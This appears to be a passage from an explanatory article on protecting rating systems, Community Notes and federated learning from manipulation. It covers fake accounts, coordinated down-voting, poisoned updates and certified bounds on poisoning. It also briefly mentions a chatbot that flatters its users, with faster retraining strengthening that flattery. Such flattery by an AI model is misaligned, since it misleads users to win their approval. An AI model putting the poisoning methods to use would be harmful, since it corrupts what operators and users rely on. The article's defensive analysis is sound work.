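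This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. If c is 1, a newcomer whose ratings are always right needs eleven ratings like Ann's to earn full influence when n is 1,000, and fourteen when n is 10,000. The information lost from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami proved that every recommender with this guarantee has to lose about that much in the worst case. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so an operator still has to make accounts costly to create.

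The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction, not the ways a false rating may influence later predictions. An attacker could also earn credit with accurate ratings of a hundred harmless clips and use it all on one piece of medical advice. The net damage would stay within the limit, but the better clips would not help anyone who followed the advice. For a large language model, the operator would also need to estimate how much a single vote changed an answer, which is much harder than in a recommender that predicts ratings.

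### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, gives less weight to support from people who usually agree with one another. Its core algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and i(u) is the user's generosity. f(u) is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, which typically corresponds to politics, and f(n) is the note's slant on the same scale. i(n) is the note's helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for. Every hour, the algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. To appear in public, a note normally needs an i(n) of at least 0.40 and an f(n) between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other checks.

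Suppose μ is 0.17, which is close to the real value, and all raters are equally generous, with i(u) = 0. A note has 900 ratings of "helpful" from users at +0.5 on the scale and 100 of "not helpful" from users at −0.5, so its average rating is 0.90. The model fits these ratings perfectly with f(n) = 1 and i(n) = 0.33, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, and would stay hidden even with another 9,000 "helpful" ratings from users at +0.5. If both groups had rated it helpful, f(n) would be 0 and i(n) would be 0.83.

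The real algorithm also pulls i(n) towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with a score of 0.83 before this correction therefore needs nine real ratings to reach 0.40, and one with a score of 0.50 needs 36.

This protects against support that takes little effort to produce, but it slows the system down. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Among unpublished notes that had passed all the core algorithm's other tests, Laprevotte found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day. For subjects that few people rate, waiting for more evidence can have the same effect as rejecting a note.

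Notes are also less useful when they are published late. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours.

### How well Community Notes resists manipulation

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, simulated an attack in which accounts fake a wide range of views. They estimate that ten such accounts would cost about $30, mostly for phone plans. In response, X added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors. It recalculates a note's score from these ratings alone and keeps the note hidden if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. The check applies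 to attackers and enthusiasts alike, so X does not have to tell them apart.

Blocking a note can be easier than getting one published. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could get only 4.0% of their targets published. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X published earlier. Adding this rule to the current system reduced the share of targeted notes that one account could block to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could get published to 17.7%.

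Bad raters can do serious damage without coordinating. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people on 20,000 notes. Coordinated raters who voted down helpful notes with one political slant could suppress nearly all of those notes once they made up 5–20% of raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Bad raters who acted separately and voted down any helpful note kept every helpful note hidden once they made up about 12% of raters.

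The algorithm has a filter that excludes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. The filter removed most bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings began to match, and the filter stopped working. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes with one slant. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while the share of other notes rose slightly. But the algorithm often misjudged a note's slant, so an operator would need another way to classify them.

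A rule based on viewpoints protects best against a group on one side of the main political divide. Accounts hired to praise a village hotel may have nothing else in common, so their support may look like broad agreement. The Oversight Board also warns that a single scale of viewpoints can miss divisions of ethnicity, religion, language or caste. A misleading note about a minority could then pass because members of the majority on both political sides approve of it.

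### Steps that depend on the diagnosis

Removing accounts makes sense if they belong to a hostile campaign, but if they belong to an honest minority, it can also harm people who weren't removed, because they may change their votes to avoid the same treatment. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched the final outcome, and made the right to write notes depend on this score. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

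Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, so the new scores may not explain the whole change. But contributors who had experienced the change of policy moved further than newcomers, which fits with their adapting to it. An operator who rewards agreement may therefore lose dissenting votes that could have revealed a mistake. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority.

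Trimming discards the most extreme contributions, and robust aggregation combines the rest with rules such as the median. Both assume that attackers' contributions look unusual. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping its overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the attacker's updates look normal and these rules miss them. Honest people's updates may also look unusual. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes evidence that robust methods often mistake updates from minority groups for attacks and exclude them.

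Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this cost with real medical data from hospitals that jointly train a model without sharing patients' records. With no attacker present, the rules had these results:

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy, heart disease (4 hospitals) | Accuracy, skin lesions (6 centres) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9% | 49.6% |
| Median | 72.8% | 44.3% |
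| Geometric median | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Krum | Needs at least 5 hospitals | 23.2% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 49.4% |

Centred clipping shortens any update that is too far from the others but does not discard it. It works like an influence cap, and it reduced performance by almost nothing when every participant was honest. The median and geometric median gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. On the heart data, that participant was a Swiss hospital with 30 patients in the training set, but on the skin data it was the largest centre, with more than half of the images.

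Malkani also ran each attack twice, once with the hostile hospital present and once with the hospital absent. The difference separates the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. These results make it possible to apply the decision rule with measured costs. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the other hospitals' patients if the server suspects Cleveland, the largest hospital in the heart data:

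| How the server combines updates | Loss if it excludes Cleveland | Loss if it keeps Cleveland and Cleveland attacks | Exclusion worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 8.2 | 15.4 | 53% |
| Average, weighted by number of patients | 1.9 | 17.6 | 11% |
| Median, equal weights | 19.1 | 18.8 | Never worthwhile |

A 30% suspicion would justify excluding Cleveland in the second row but not in the first. Excluding a hospital would also harm its own patients. In the worst case in the heart data, the model was 34.4 points less accurate for a hospital's patients when that hospital did not take part.

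A small set of trusted examples can help an operator avoid removing honest participants. Some systems give more weight to participants whom the model serves badly. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these participants then send unusually large updates, so a filter based on size may remove the participants the system is trying to help. Its method uses 20 trusted examples of each category to check whether an update could have come from a plausible mixture of examples. The method rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from badly served honest participants, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 points higher than that of the best alternative.

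Faster retraining is the usual response to drift, but it can make the problem worse. If the shift comes from a coordinated campaign, the model learns from the false votes sooner. If the system itself caused the shift, as with a chatbot that flatters its users, faster retraining feeds their reactions back to the model sooner and may strengthen the flattery.

### Certified protection

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that a given kind of attack can do. Most certificates for poisoning cover an attacker who alters a fixed dataset once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for systems that learn continuously while an attacker watches every update and adapts. In its model, each new piece of data has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who can choose anything within a permitted range.

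The video site's running average, updated after each vote, shows roughly how large such a guarantee can be. Let s be the typical long-run error (the root mean square), η the weight of each new vote, R the largest distance between a false vote and the honest average, and σ² the variance of honest votes. For any strategy the attacker chooses,

(2 − η)s² ≤ 2(1 − η)εRs + η[εR² + (1 − ε)σ²]

If honest approval is 0.40, R is 0.6 and σ² is 0.24. With η = 0.001, the error is at most 0.011 without an attacker, 0.014 if 1% of votes are false, and 0.034 if 5% are. At 5%, an attacker who approves of everything moves the average by 0.03, so one who adapts to the system can move it only slightly further.

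Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for simple image classifiers and for a model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness, assuming that 1% to 5% of the data was poisoned. On the image tasks, the harm from three kinds of simulated attack always stayed below the certified limit. That limit depended heavily on the learning algorithm's settings, so the researchers also used the certificates to choose settings that balance accuracy against protection.

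Like other guarantees based on a poisoned fraction, this one assumes honest users do not change. The operator must also know the largest plausible poisoned fraction, which could be far above 5% on a subject that few people rate. Bose and colleagues give examples for averages and linear models, which add up weighted features. They leave deep learning, including training whole chatbots on feedback, to future work.

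### An order of investigation

If the system is already giving dangerous answers, the operator should restore an earlier version or block those answers before looking for the cause. Otherwise, the operator can hold back the suspicious data and start with quick checks that don't involve accusing anyone.

1. Read the release log. A new model, a moved button or a change in how the software records votes may explain the shift within minutes. If there is a holdout group, compare it with the other users.

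2. Look for outside events. Search the news, holidays, recent help pages and public forums for anything that could have prompted the votes. Note the time and subject of any headline for the later tests, since it does not rule out a campaign.

3. Find out who changed. Separate changes among existing accounts from the effect of accounts that joined or left, then break down the result by subject, country and language.

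4. Test for coordination. Use a null model that allows for the event and the shared interests found so far. Check any suspicious group again on new records, and look for shared payment cards or devices.

5. Measure the effect on the model. Retrain it without the suspected group, and also without random groups of the same size. Compare the versions on trusted examples, including examples from the minority that the suspected group may represent. If the group makes no difference to any answer that matters, the operator can stop restricting it without settling its motives, as long as it keeps watching for accounts it may have missed.

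6. Ask people. Phone the village hotel to find out whether it has closed, have a doctor check the disputed dose, and invite some of the voters to explain their votes. If there is an organiser, ask what members were told to do. Before any ban, give the account holders the evidence and a chance to answer it, since a person whose browser extension cast the votes may not know that they exist.
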